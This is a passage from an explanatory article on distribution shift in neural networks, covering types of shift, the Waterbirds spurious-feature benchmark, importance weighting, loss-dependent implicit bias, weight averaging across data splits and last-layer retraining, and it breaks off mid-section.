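# Distribution shift and what a neural network has learned: how much should change when the inputs change?

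## Distribution shift, learned features and the generalisation gap

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it is used on afterwards. Much of the research on it concerns neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights until their answers fit a set of examples. A network can score almost perfectly on inputs like its training examples but do badly on inputs that a person would find no harder. Researchers disagree about whether a network that fails in this way has learned the wrong thing or has learned the right thing and used it poorly.

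A common illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining birds from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull or mallard) or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, while in the test pictures each kind of bird appears equally often over both. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 show a waterbird on land.

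A network can therefore label the training pictures almost equally well by the bird or by the background. The bird's appearance is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label, while the background is a spurious feature, meaning that it is only correlated with the label in this training set. A standard network classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly on average, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%.

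### What can shift

The probabilities with which inputs and labels occur together form a joint distribution, written P(x, y), where x is an input such as a picture and y is its label. Training examples follow one joint distribution, the training distribution, and test examples follow another, which may or may not be the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when the two are equal and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ. A joint distribution also splits into factors, in either of two ways:

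P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y)

P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y given x) is the probability of each label for a particular input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses these factors to define three types of shift. The examples below come from the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
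|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A classifier of cats and dogs trains on photographs and then meets cartoons |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Possibly P(x) | Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks |

The names for types of shift vary between papers. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for a change in P(y given x), while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, uses "label shift" for the same change.

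Without some restriction on the shift, nobody can say what a network ought to do. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which each picture is as common as before, but all cats now count as dogs and all dogs as cats. No method could detect this change from unlabelled pictures alone. Covariate shift rules this case out, because the right answer for each input stays the same. Most of the experiments in the language-processing review examine covariate shift. Failure is most puzzling under this type of shift, since a rule that was right for every input would still be right.

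Waterbirds is largely a covariate shift, because a gull is a waterbird whatever the background. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats it as probably a mixture of covariate and label shift, because the shares of the two kinds of bird also change. But the type of shift depends on what counts as the input. Suppose, for simplicity, that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. A picture with a water background then shows a waterbird with probability 0.95 in training and 0.5 in the test set. The same change is therefore a covariate shift if the input is the whole picture, but a concept shift if the input is only the background, because the probability of each label given the background has changed.

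### Two questions that look alike

When a network that has finished training on Waterbirds receives a picture of a gull in a bamboo forest, its activations, the numbers its neurons produce in response to the picture, will differ from those for a gull at sea. Its weights stay the same, so it still has whatever it learned in training, but that may not produce the right answer for this picture.

If we instead train a new network on pictures in which half the gulls stand in forests, its weights may differ from the first network's, and the two networks may compute different things from the same picture. Let f(x; w) be the answer that a network with weights w gives for an input x. The first experiment compares f(x; w) with f(x′; w), and the second compares f(x; w) with f(x; w′).

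*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* formally distinguishes a finished network from the procedure that produces it. It describes the network with a probability distribution over test labels, given the test inputs and a fixed set of weights, and the procedure with a distribution over weights, given the training data, the training settings and the starting weights. Studies of the procedure also have to test finished networks, which is one reason questions about the two are easy to confuse.

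Evidence about how well a network handles new inputs does not settle whether training on those inputs would have produced different features, or vice versa. A network that fails on gulls in forests may still compute the shape of the bill but give it too little weight, in which case training on balanced data need not have produced any new features. If a network trained on photographs and another trained on cartoons learn different features, the photograph features might still work well on cartoons. For example, a network trained on photographs may have outline detectors that also work on cartoons, but that is no reason to think that a network trained only on cartoons would have developed a fur detector.

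### What "learned" can refer to

The most literal answer to what a network has learned is its weights. They are easy to record but hard to compare, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the network's outputs. Many quite different sets of weights can also reach the same loss, the error score that training reduces. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, emphasise that these sets may solve the problem in different ways and behave differently outside the training distribution.

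"What a network has learned" can instead mean its input-output function, which is the answer it gives to every possible input. Researchers measure this function on test sets, by counting correct answers or checking how often two networks agree, so they know it only for the inputs they have tried.

A network's representation of an input is the set of numbers it computes internally between the input and the answer. For N inputs and a layer of D neurons, these numbers form a table with N rows and D columns, and a feature is a property that one can read from the table, such as the presence of water in a picture. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of comparing such tables. The hard part is deciding which differences count. Reordering the columns should not count, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Some researchers would also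 ignore any invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo it. Others object that a measure that ignores all such transformations becomes useless when there are more neurons than inputs, because it then treats all representations of full rank as equivalent.

If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer alone explains the difference. But two networks can behave identically and still have different representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the drawing shows the whole function. One network draws a skull correctly at every pixel, yet changes to its weights reveal two uncorrelated but entangled pathways for the two sides of a symmetrical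 face. Testing the network on every input would not reveal this odd structure.

The readout is the final step, usually one linear layer, that turns the representation into an answer. It can fail even when the representation is sound. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land". A readout that multiplies the bird by 0.3 and the background by 0.9, and calls any positive total a waterbird, correctly classifies a gull at sea (0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2) but misclassifies a gull in a forest (0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6). Swapping the two multipliers raises the forest gull's total to 0.6, which corrects the error without changing the representation. To test for this in a real network, researchers freeze everything below the last layer and fit a new readout.

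A probe works on a similar principle but is used to inspect the network without changing its answers. The experimenter freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, records the representation at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a chosen property from that representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used one linear classifier for each layer and blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so that training the probes did not change it. Training a linear classifier is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution.

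High probe accuracy on held-out inputs shows that the property is available in the representation in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, repeats this warning. A complex probe may also compute the property itself from information that the network never used for that purpose, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. Low accuracy does not show that the property is absent, because it may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

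The meaning of a probe's success after a shift also depends on the probe's training data. If a probe trained on photographs still works on cartoons, this shows that the same activations carry the same information in both. Success with a new probe trained on cartoons shows only that the representation contains the information, possibly in different activations.

### The two gaps

Suppose that a network labels 99% of its training examples correctly, 92% of fresh examples from the same distribution, and 80% of examples after a shift. Then:

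generalisation gap = 99 − 92 = 7 points

distribution gap = 92 − 80 = 12 points

The generalisation gap is the fall in accuracy from the training examples to new examples of the same kind, and it exists even without distribution shift. The distribution gap is the further fall when the kind of example changes. The term "distribution gap" comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who use "generalization gap" more narrowly, for the random error from testing on a finite sample. Sagawa and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the fall from training to test, and they compute it separately for each group. On Waterbirds, the fall was 2.7 points on average and 40 points in the worst group.

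Neither number measures features, and the distribution gap doesn't cleanly measure the shift either, because the new inputs may be harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that has to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Densely grown wheat makes the heads harder to pick out for any network, whichever fields it trained on. In the calculation above, if a network trained on the new kind of example also reached only 85%, difficulty would account for 7 of the 12 points and training on something else for the other 5.

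Koh and colleagues therefore prefer, where they have the data, to keep the test images fixed and vary the training data. On the wheat images, a network trained on a mixture that included the test regions scored 63.3%, while one trained without them scored 49.6%. This comparison uses two sets of weights, whereas the ordinary distribution gap is measured with one, so "the drop from distribution shift" sometimes means different things in different papers.

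### How researchers build an OOD test

The mildest way to change the test data is to collect it again by the same procedure. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and for the smaller CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used the same photo-sharing site and the same period, and hired online workers to check the labels as the original team had. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When they kept only the easiest of the candidate images, ImageNet accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Small decisions about which images to keep were therefore enough to cause an unintended shift.

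Artificially corrupting images gives the experimenter more control. ImageNet-C, the best-known set of corrupted images, adds blur, noise and similar damage in graded amounts. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that networks now train on vast numbers of web images, many of them blurred or badly compressed, so a high score may reflect training on similar damage more than robustness to it. Whether a test is OOD depends on the training set, so a test can stop being OOD even if its images stay the same. They devised six stranger distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures and images cut into bent vertical lines. The scores of most of the 58 networks they tested varied far more on these than on ImageNet-C, though the best networks matched or beat the best human observers.

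A third approach takes data from new places. WILDS tests networks on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, and on animal photographs from camera traps not used in training. On the slides, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%. These shifts are realistic but not representative of real shifts, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They also list datasets where the shift reduced performance only slightly, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations.

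None of these tests shows which rule a network follows, so researchers use examples on which two rules disagree, such as the gull in the forest. In one collection of sentence pairs, words such as "never" tend to appear when the second sentence contradicts the first. A pair that contains "never" but no contradiction therefore distinguishes a network that compares meanings from one that spots the word. HANS, a challenge set for the same task, consists of examples designed to make such shortcuts fail.

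The direction of a model's errors can also be informative. In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, one model scored 34.56% on the harder OOD images, where guessing would score 50%. A model that had only lost the relevant information should score near 50%. A score well below that suggests that the model uses a rule that tends to give the wrong answer on these images, or that the selection favoured images such models get wrong.

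### Five views

There are five main views of how much should change when the inputs change. The first is that very little should, provided that the network can represent the true rule and has enough data covering the relevant inputs, because under covariate shift only the mixture of inputs changes, and the same rule is best for every mixture. The second is that networks learn the core features even from skewed data, so a shift harms only the readout from those features. A third, more pessimistic view is that training leaves behaviour on new kinds of input undetermined, and networks that score equally on familiar inputs can differ on unfamiliar ones just because they started from different random weights. The fourth is that the proportions of different examples in the training data determine which of several competing rules a network learns. The fifth is that the effect of a small shift can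 be calculated from how the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data, responds to a slight change in the training distribution.

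## The view that little should change if the network can fit the truth

A model that gives the right answer for every input should need no correction under covariate shift. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) worked out when this holds for maximum-likelihood fitting, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable.

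The result depends on whether the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probability of every label for every input. If it is, ordinary fitting approaches that setting as the data grow, whichever inputs are common in training. A misspecified model has no such setting, so it must make errors on some inputs, and the fit with the smallest overall error depends on which inputs are common.

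### A straight line and a quadratic

Suppose that the true relation is y = x², with no noise, and that we fit a straight line by minimising the mean squared error. (This is the same as maximum likelihood if errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread.) The best line depends on the range over which the training inputs are evenly spread:

| Training inputs | Best line | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
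|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | y = x − 1/6 | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| [1, 2] | y = 3x − 13/6 | 241/180 | 1/180 |
| [0, 2] | y = 2x − 2/3 | 16/180 | 16/180 |

The curve is steeper on [1, 2] than on [0, 1], so the slope of the best-fitting line rises from 1 to 3. The line fitted on [0, 1] has an error of 1/180 there and 241/180 on [1, 2], although the true function is x² on both ranges. A quadratic model, a + bx + cx², learns a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1 from either range and makes no error on the other.

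Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, give a short proof of the general result. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and θ* for the setting that matches the truth, and let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Then:

average loss(θ) − average loss(θ*) = average over x of KL(truth at x, model at x) ≥ 0

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are equal. It is zero for every x at θ*, so θ* has the lowest possible average loss however we weight the inputs.

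The proof shows that θ* is a best fit, but other parameter settings might fit the training inputs equally well. The quadratic model extends correctly to [1, 2] only because three points determine a quadratic everywhere. A flexible network trained on [0, 1] could fit x² there and output almost anything on [1, 2]. The view that training leaves behaviour on new kinds of input undetermined starts from this possibility.

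Even a well-specified model can suffer from a shift when data are limited. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that, with n training examples, the extra loss on the test distribution is at most roughly proportional to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test distributions, which measure how strongly inputs from each would constrain the parameters, and Tr sums the diagonal entries of the product. For the quadratic model with noise in y, the trace is 3 if the test inputs come from [0, 1], like the training inputs, and 255 if they come from [1, 2]. The model therefore needs about 85 times as many training examples to predict as precisely on [1, 2]. But no other method can do better than maximum likelihood here by more than a constant factor, because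 the difficulty comes from the data.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. That may be true, but their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. A larger network is more likely to have some setting of the weights that matches the truth, but the data are less likely to single out that setting. Ge and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, for a much more flexible family of functions, ordinary fitting can be worse than the best available method under covariate shift.

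### Importance weighting

If a model can't fit the truth everywhere, we would like it to fit best where the test inputs fall. Importance weighting does this using only labelled training examples. Write L(x) for the model's average loss on input x. Its average loss on the test distribution is then:

sum over x of P_test(x) · L(x) = sum over x of P_train(x) · [P_test(x) / P_train(x)] · L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by the ratio in brackets, its importance weight. The step requires L(x) to be the same under both distributions. This holds under covariate shift because P(y given x) doesn't change.

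Suppose the training inputs cover [0, 2] and the test inputs cover only [1, 2]. The importance weight is 2 on [1, 2] and 0 elsewhere, so the weighted fit is the steeper line y = 3x − 13/6. Its error on the test inputs is 1/180, compared with 16/180 for the unweighted line. But if the training inputs cover only [0, 1], the method fails because there are no training examples between 1 and 2 to weight more heavily.

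Shimodaira showed that these weights are best for a misspecified model when the sample is large, while equal weights are best for a well-specified one. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies in between. The full weights are not always best because they make the fit depend on fewer examples. To offset the 95:5 split in Waterbirds, each of the 56 training pictures of a waterbird on land would have to count 19 times as much as a picture of one on water, so any peculiarity those 56 pictures share would have a large effect on the fit.

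The weights can also add noise to the fit when the shift has nothing to do with the labels. If the test photographs are slightly darker, for example, darker training photographs receive larger weights even if brightness is irrelevant to the answer. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first train a representation that keeps the information relevant to the labels, then calculate the importance weights from it. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

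### Why the importance weights can stop mattering

A large network can often classify every training example correctly. It then has no errors to trade off against each other, so it is less clear what giving some examples more weight could change. But the loss still isn't zero, and training continues to reduce it.

When a linear classifier is trained on two classes that a straight boundary can separate completely, its weights grow without limit. The classifier gives each point a score, and the point's margin, m, is how far that score lies on the correct side of zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is close to exp(−m) when m is large. Once every point is on the correct side, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and reduces the loss without moving the boundary. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights.

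Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the boundary nevertheless converges under gradient descent, the standard method of reducing the loss in small steps. It approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training points. As the margins grow, exp(−m) shrinks much faster for distant points than for near ones, so almost all of the gradient eventually comes from the nearest points.

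Now let an example have importance weight c. Its loss is

c · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln c))

Counting an example 256 times therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This change is large if the margins are around 5 but negligible if they are around 5,000. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler argument for whole-number weights. Counting a point 256 times is the same as putting 256 copies of it in the training set, and extra copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

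This happens very slowly because the margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so an offset of 5.5 could still matter after a million steps. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that importance-weighted training reaches the same maximum-margin boundary as unweighted training, at the same logarithmic rate, although good weights can speed it up by a constant factor. If no straight boundary separates the classes, a linear classifier has to make errors, and the importance weights permanently affect where it makes them.

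### Cats and dogs

These proofs are mostly about linear classifiers. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether realistic networks behave the same way. They trained an image network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. They tried 17 class weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and ran each weighting nine times with different random seeds.

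Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect. Byrd and Lipton also found that, on average, 82% of the networks with different class weights gave a test picture the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same class weights but different random seeds. On pictures from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, such as ships and frogs, the figures were 74% and 71%.

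Changing the class weights by a factor of up to 65,536 thus seems to have mattered no more than changing the random seed. But the 82% compares majority votes over nine seeds for each class weighting, which removes much of the random variation, whereas the 78% compares individual networks. Individual networks with different class weights would probably agree less than 82% of the time. Both percentages are also less impressive than they look, because with only two possible labels, more than half of any odd number of networks must agree.

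These networks had not found the truth either, so that cannot be why the class weights had little effect on them. Their test accuracy was between 80% and 85%, so they were wrong about at least 15% of new pictures. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training pictures in each class the wrong label, the class weights still had little effect, even though a network that fits all of those labels has learned some false ones. The networks shared the ability to fit every training example, which is a much weaker condition than Shimodaira's.

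The experiment also tests a different kind of shift. Byrd and Lipton varied how much each class counted, which imitates label shift, but kept the pictures the same. Their result therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the networks had trained on different pictures. When they did remove some of the pictures of one animal, the networks assigned more test pictures to the other, and giving the more common animal a smaller weight didn't restore the balance.

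The maximum-margin argument explains why removing examples differs from down-weighting them. An example with weight 1/256 still has a margin, and if it is close to the boundary it will eventually help determine where the boundary lies, which a removed example can't do. Sampling more dogs from the world also differs from giving more weight to the dogs already in the training set, because it adds new examples in new places.

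L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the effect of the class weights, presumably because the penalty stops the margins from growing so large that the offset becomes negligible. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each training step and doesn't penalise large weights, didn't restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward for practitioners, since the influence of the class weights then depends on the strength of a penalty that people normally choose for other reasons.

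Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme class weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually train BERT on such a task for three or four. Many networks in practical use will therefore still be affected by the weights their developers chose.

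Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment on a smaller scale, with three seeds and weights of up to 128:1, and found that the effect of the weights faded after about 230 epochs. Vo also tested a covariate shift by merging cats and dogs into "animals" and cars and trucks into "vehicles", then changing the proportions within each group. Importance weighting didn't help, but this is hardly evidence against it, because the networks did no better than guessing at a task that should be easy. Validation accuracy was about 50% with or without the weights, even when there was no shift.

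### The choice of loss

Wang and colleagues replied that importance weights stop mattering because of the loss function, and that the size of the network is not to blame. They replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with a polynomial one, so that the loss for a large margin m is roughly 1/m^α, where α is a positive constant. With α = 1, an example with importance weight c has the loss

c / m = 1 / (m / c)

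With the new loss, counting an example 256 times has the same effect as dividing its margin by 256, which matters just as much at a margin of 5,000 as at a margin of 5. With cross-entropy, the weight subtracts a fixed amount from the margin, an amount that becomes negligible as the margins grow. Wang and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent on the new loss tends to a boundary that depends on the importance weights.

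They also analysed a case in which one class outnumbers the other by τ to 1 in the training data but the two are equally common in the test data. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least one in eight test examples. With the polynomial loss, the error can fall to zero as the amount of data and the number of input dimensions grow together. The importance weight that achieves this is about τ³ rather than the usual τ, so a ten-to-one imbalance needs a weight of about 1,000.

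The experiments used real networks, trained without regularisation until they classified every training example correctly. One task was again cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. The other used CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The network had to tell blonde from dark hair, and the person's recorded sex was a spurious feature. The smallest of the four combinations of hair colour and sex had only 33 training pictures, while the test set had 180 of each. Importance weighting had little effect with cross-entropy but improved accuracy on both tasks with the polynomial loss, which outperformed cross-entropy by as much as 9%.

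This makes it harder to use Byrd and Lipton's result to support the view that little should change. Two networks of the same size can fit the same examples perfectly, yet how heavily each example counted in training will have a lasting effect on one network and an effect that eventually fades on the other. Whether the effect lasts depends on the loss and on when training stops, which have little to do with whether the network can represent the truth.

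In practice, the advantage of the new loss was smaller. When Wang and colleagues stopped training early, importance weighting helped with cross-entropy too, and the two losses performed fairly similarly on CelebA. Discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size was strongly competitive on both tasks, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples works where down-weighting them does not.

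Later results are mixed. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed that large models trained with a broad class of reweighting methods, including those that keep adjusting the importance weights during training, end up close to models trained without reweighting. A regularisation penalty doesn't help if it is too small to affect training accuracy. This is compatible with the partial effect that Byrd and Lipton saw from L2 regularisation, since a stronger penalty can stop a network from fitting its training data so closely.

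Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, are more optimistic. They report that methods that estimate the importance weights during training have performed strongly on large modern datasets, and they propose a version that needs less computation. It is hard to say how far this conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' result. That result concerns where training ends up, and a method can help a network that stops training well before that point.

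*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined networks that have to work out a new task from examples in their input. It reweighted the training tasks to imitate a more even spread. The effect was negligible for one family of task distributions, but there was some benefit for another, mainly when the test tasks were very different from the training tasks. In some language models, reweighting can have a larger effect and change the algorithm that the network learns, as discussed under the view that the effect of a small shift can be calculated.

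### Averaging networks trained on different data

Changing the importance weights doesn't change the training examples. A more direct test of whether the data matter is to train two copies of a network on different examples and compare them. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) did this in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, checking whether the two networks' weights could be averaged without loss of accuracy.

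They gave both copies the same starting weights and trained each on a different half of the data. If w_A and w_B are the final weights, the mixtures (1 − λ)w_A + λw_B form a straight line between them as λ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the amount by which the highest loss on this line exceeds the average loss of the two endpoints:

barrier = highest loss on the line − ½ · [loss(w_A) + loss(w_B)]

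A barrier near zero suggests that the two copies have learned versions of the same solution. A high barrier means that a mixture of the two works much worse than either copy alone.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers split handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 pictures at random into halves with the same number of each label. They updated the weights after every 32 pictures and used the same order of labels for both copies of the network. Averaging networks with one hidden layer lowered accuracy by no more than about 5%. The deeper networks usually showed clear barriers and large falls in accuracy.

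Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, because one half might happen to contain more slanted handwriting or more of a certain breed of dog. But random halves of a dataset are samples from the same distribution, so the difference between them is not a covariate shift in the usual sense. If deep networks can end up with incompatible weights after training on two such samples, then incompatible weights after a real shift may not be due to the shift.

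The barriers also depended on how the networks trained. They shrank, and in some cases disappeared, when the researchers used more pictures for each update or made each update smaller. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with a formula for the amount of random noise in training:

g = ε · (N/B − 1)

ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update; N is the number of training examples; and B is the number used for each update. For half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 pictures) and a learning rate of 0.001, increasing B from 32 to 1,024 reduces g from 0.78 to about 0.02. With less noise, the two copies follow similar paths and end up with similar weights. The two halves of the data evidently didn't require different solutions, although noisy training could turn small differences between the halves into large differences in the weights.

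Real differences between the datasets had an effect even under gentler training. In one experiment, one copy received 20% of the images with labels 0–4 and 80% of those with labels 5–9, and the other copy received the rest. ResNets, a widely used type of deep image network, had barriers between them when trained this way, but not when the halves were balanced and only the order of the data differed, so the imbalance seems to have caused the barriers. Plain fully connected networks had no barriers even with the imbalanced split.

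Hepburn and colleagues tested the largest change in inputs by training the two copies on satellite images of the same scenes at different wavelengths, such as blue light for one and green for the other. They found that a low barrier doesn't guarantee that averaging is harmless. The barriers were close to zero, but the averaged networks could still score up to 15% lower than the originals, with larger drops when the wavelengths were further apart.

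Hepburn and colleagues also found that when training conditions kept the noise low, networks trained from the same starting weights on different halves of CIFAR-10 had no barrier between them, while networks trained on the same half from different starting weights did. As in the cats-and-dogs experiment, the random start mattered at least as much as the change in the data. But two networks with different starting weights may compute the same features with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated neurons. Reordering the neurons before averaging can remove some of these barriers, so a barrier alone doesn't show that two networks have learned different things.

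## The view that the features survive and only the last step fails

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network that fails on Waterbirds has usually learned what the birds look like, but that its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, make a similar claim about networks trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, and tested on another, such as sketches.

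Unlike the view that little should change, this view allows for the network's answers to be badly wrong after a shift, but it implies that changing the last layer should be enough to correct them.

### Removing the background

The Waterbirds training set contains four groups of very different sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

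Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of this dataset in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They trained a ResNet on each version, then tested it on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. They also trained one network only on pictures of birds against grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
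|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation became stronger, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell sharply, but accuracy on grey backgrounds hardly changed. The network in the third row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it could tell the birds apart almost as well as a network trained on balanced data when there was no background to mislead it.

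The network in the last row had no chance to learn a link between birds and backgrounds, but it still scored only 75.2% on ordinary pictures. Some of the trouble with backgrounds may therefore come from their being unfamiliar rather than from any correlation in the training data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When the two were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on pictures with the birds removed. So the networks use whatever features correlate with the label, not backgrounds in particular.

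The network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network combines the two features roughly by adding them, like the simple readout described earlier, which added 0.3 times the bird to 0.9 times the background. If so, a grey background removes the background term, and a better readout could shrink that term.

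### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' method for finding a better readout has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the skewed training set.
2. Discard the readout and freeze everything below it.
3. Collect a small set of labelled pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. For Waterbirds, they took these from the validation data, keeping every picture in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
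4. Run these pictures through the frozen network and record the representation of each one, which has 2,048 numbers. Rescale each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
5. Fit a new linear classifier to these representations, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. Repeat this with ten random selections of pictures and average the resulting weights.

The penalty is there because the new readout has 2,048 inputs and only about 500 pictures to learn from. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

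They compared the results with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network while giving extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Two of the four tasks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, use text. MultiNLI is the collection of sentence pairs in which "never" is a spurious sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

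| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer thus did about as well as a method that needs a group label for every training example. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds, with the groups weighted as in the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The background does help identify a bird when most birds appear where one would expect them.

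The method also worked when the network had trained without any examples from the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, such a network had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%. Retraining its last layer on held-out pictures raised this to 89.9%.

To test whether group DRO produces better features than standard training, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) retrained the last layers of networks trained each way. The networks then performed similarly, so most of group DRO's advantage seems to have come from a better last layer.

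Some earlier experiments had found that retraining helps even when nobody balances the new data, which is harder to explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit depended on the proportions of the groups. When the new data had the same proportions as the training data, retraining the last layer brought no improvement. They had first suspected that training squeezes the representations of each class into a tight cluster around its average, which the largest group dominates, and that new pictures would not be squeezed and so might lead to a fairer boundary. But they found little sign of such squeezing over the usual length of training.

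So the frozen network may have features for both the bird and the background, but the skewed data doesn't show clearly enough which of them the last layer should use. Someone has to supply that information from outside, and retraining the last layer is a way to use it that takes little compute.

### Using examples from the new domain

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a harder kind of shift, in which the test images come from a domain absent from the training data. One of their benchmarks, PACS, has four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on three and has to classify images from the fourth.

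They trained a ResNet in the ordinary way on the training domains, froze its features, and then fitted a new linear readout using labelled images from all the domains, including the test domain. They call this "cheating" because the test domain would be unavailable in a fair test, though they never trained on the images used for scoring. For comparison, they trained every layer of a second network on all the domains.

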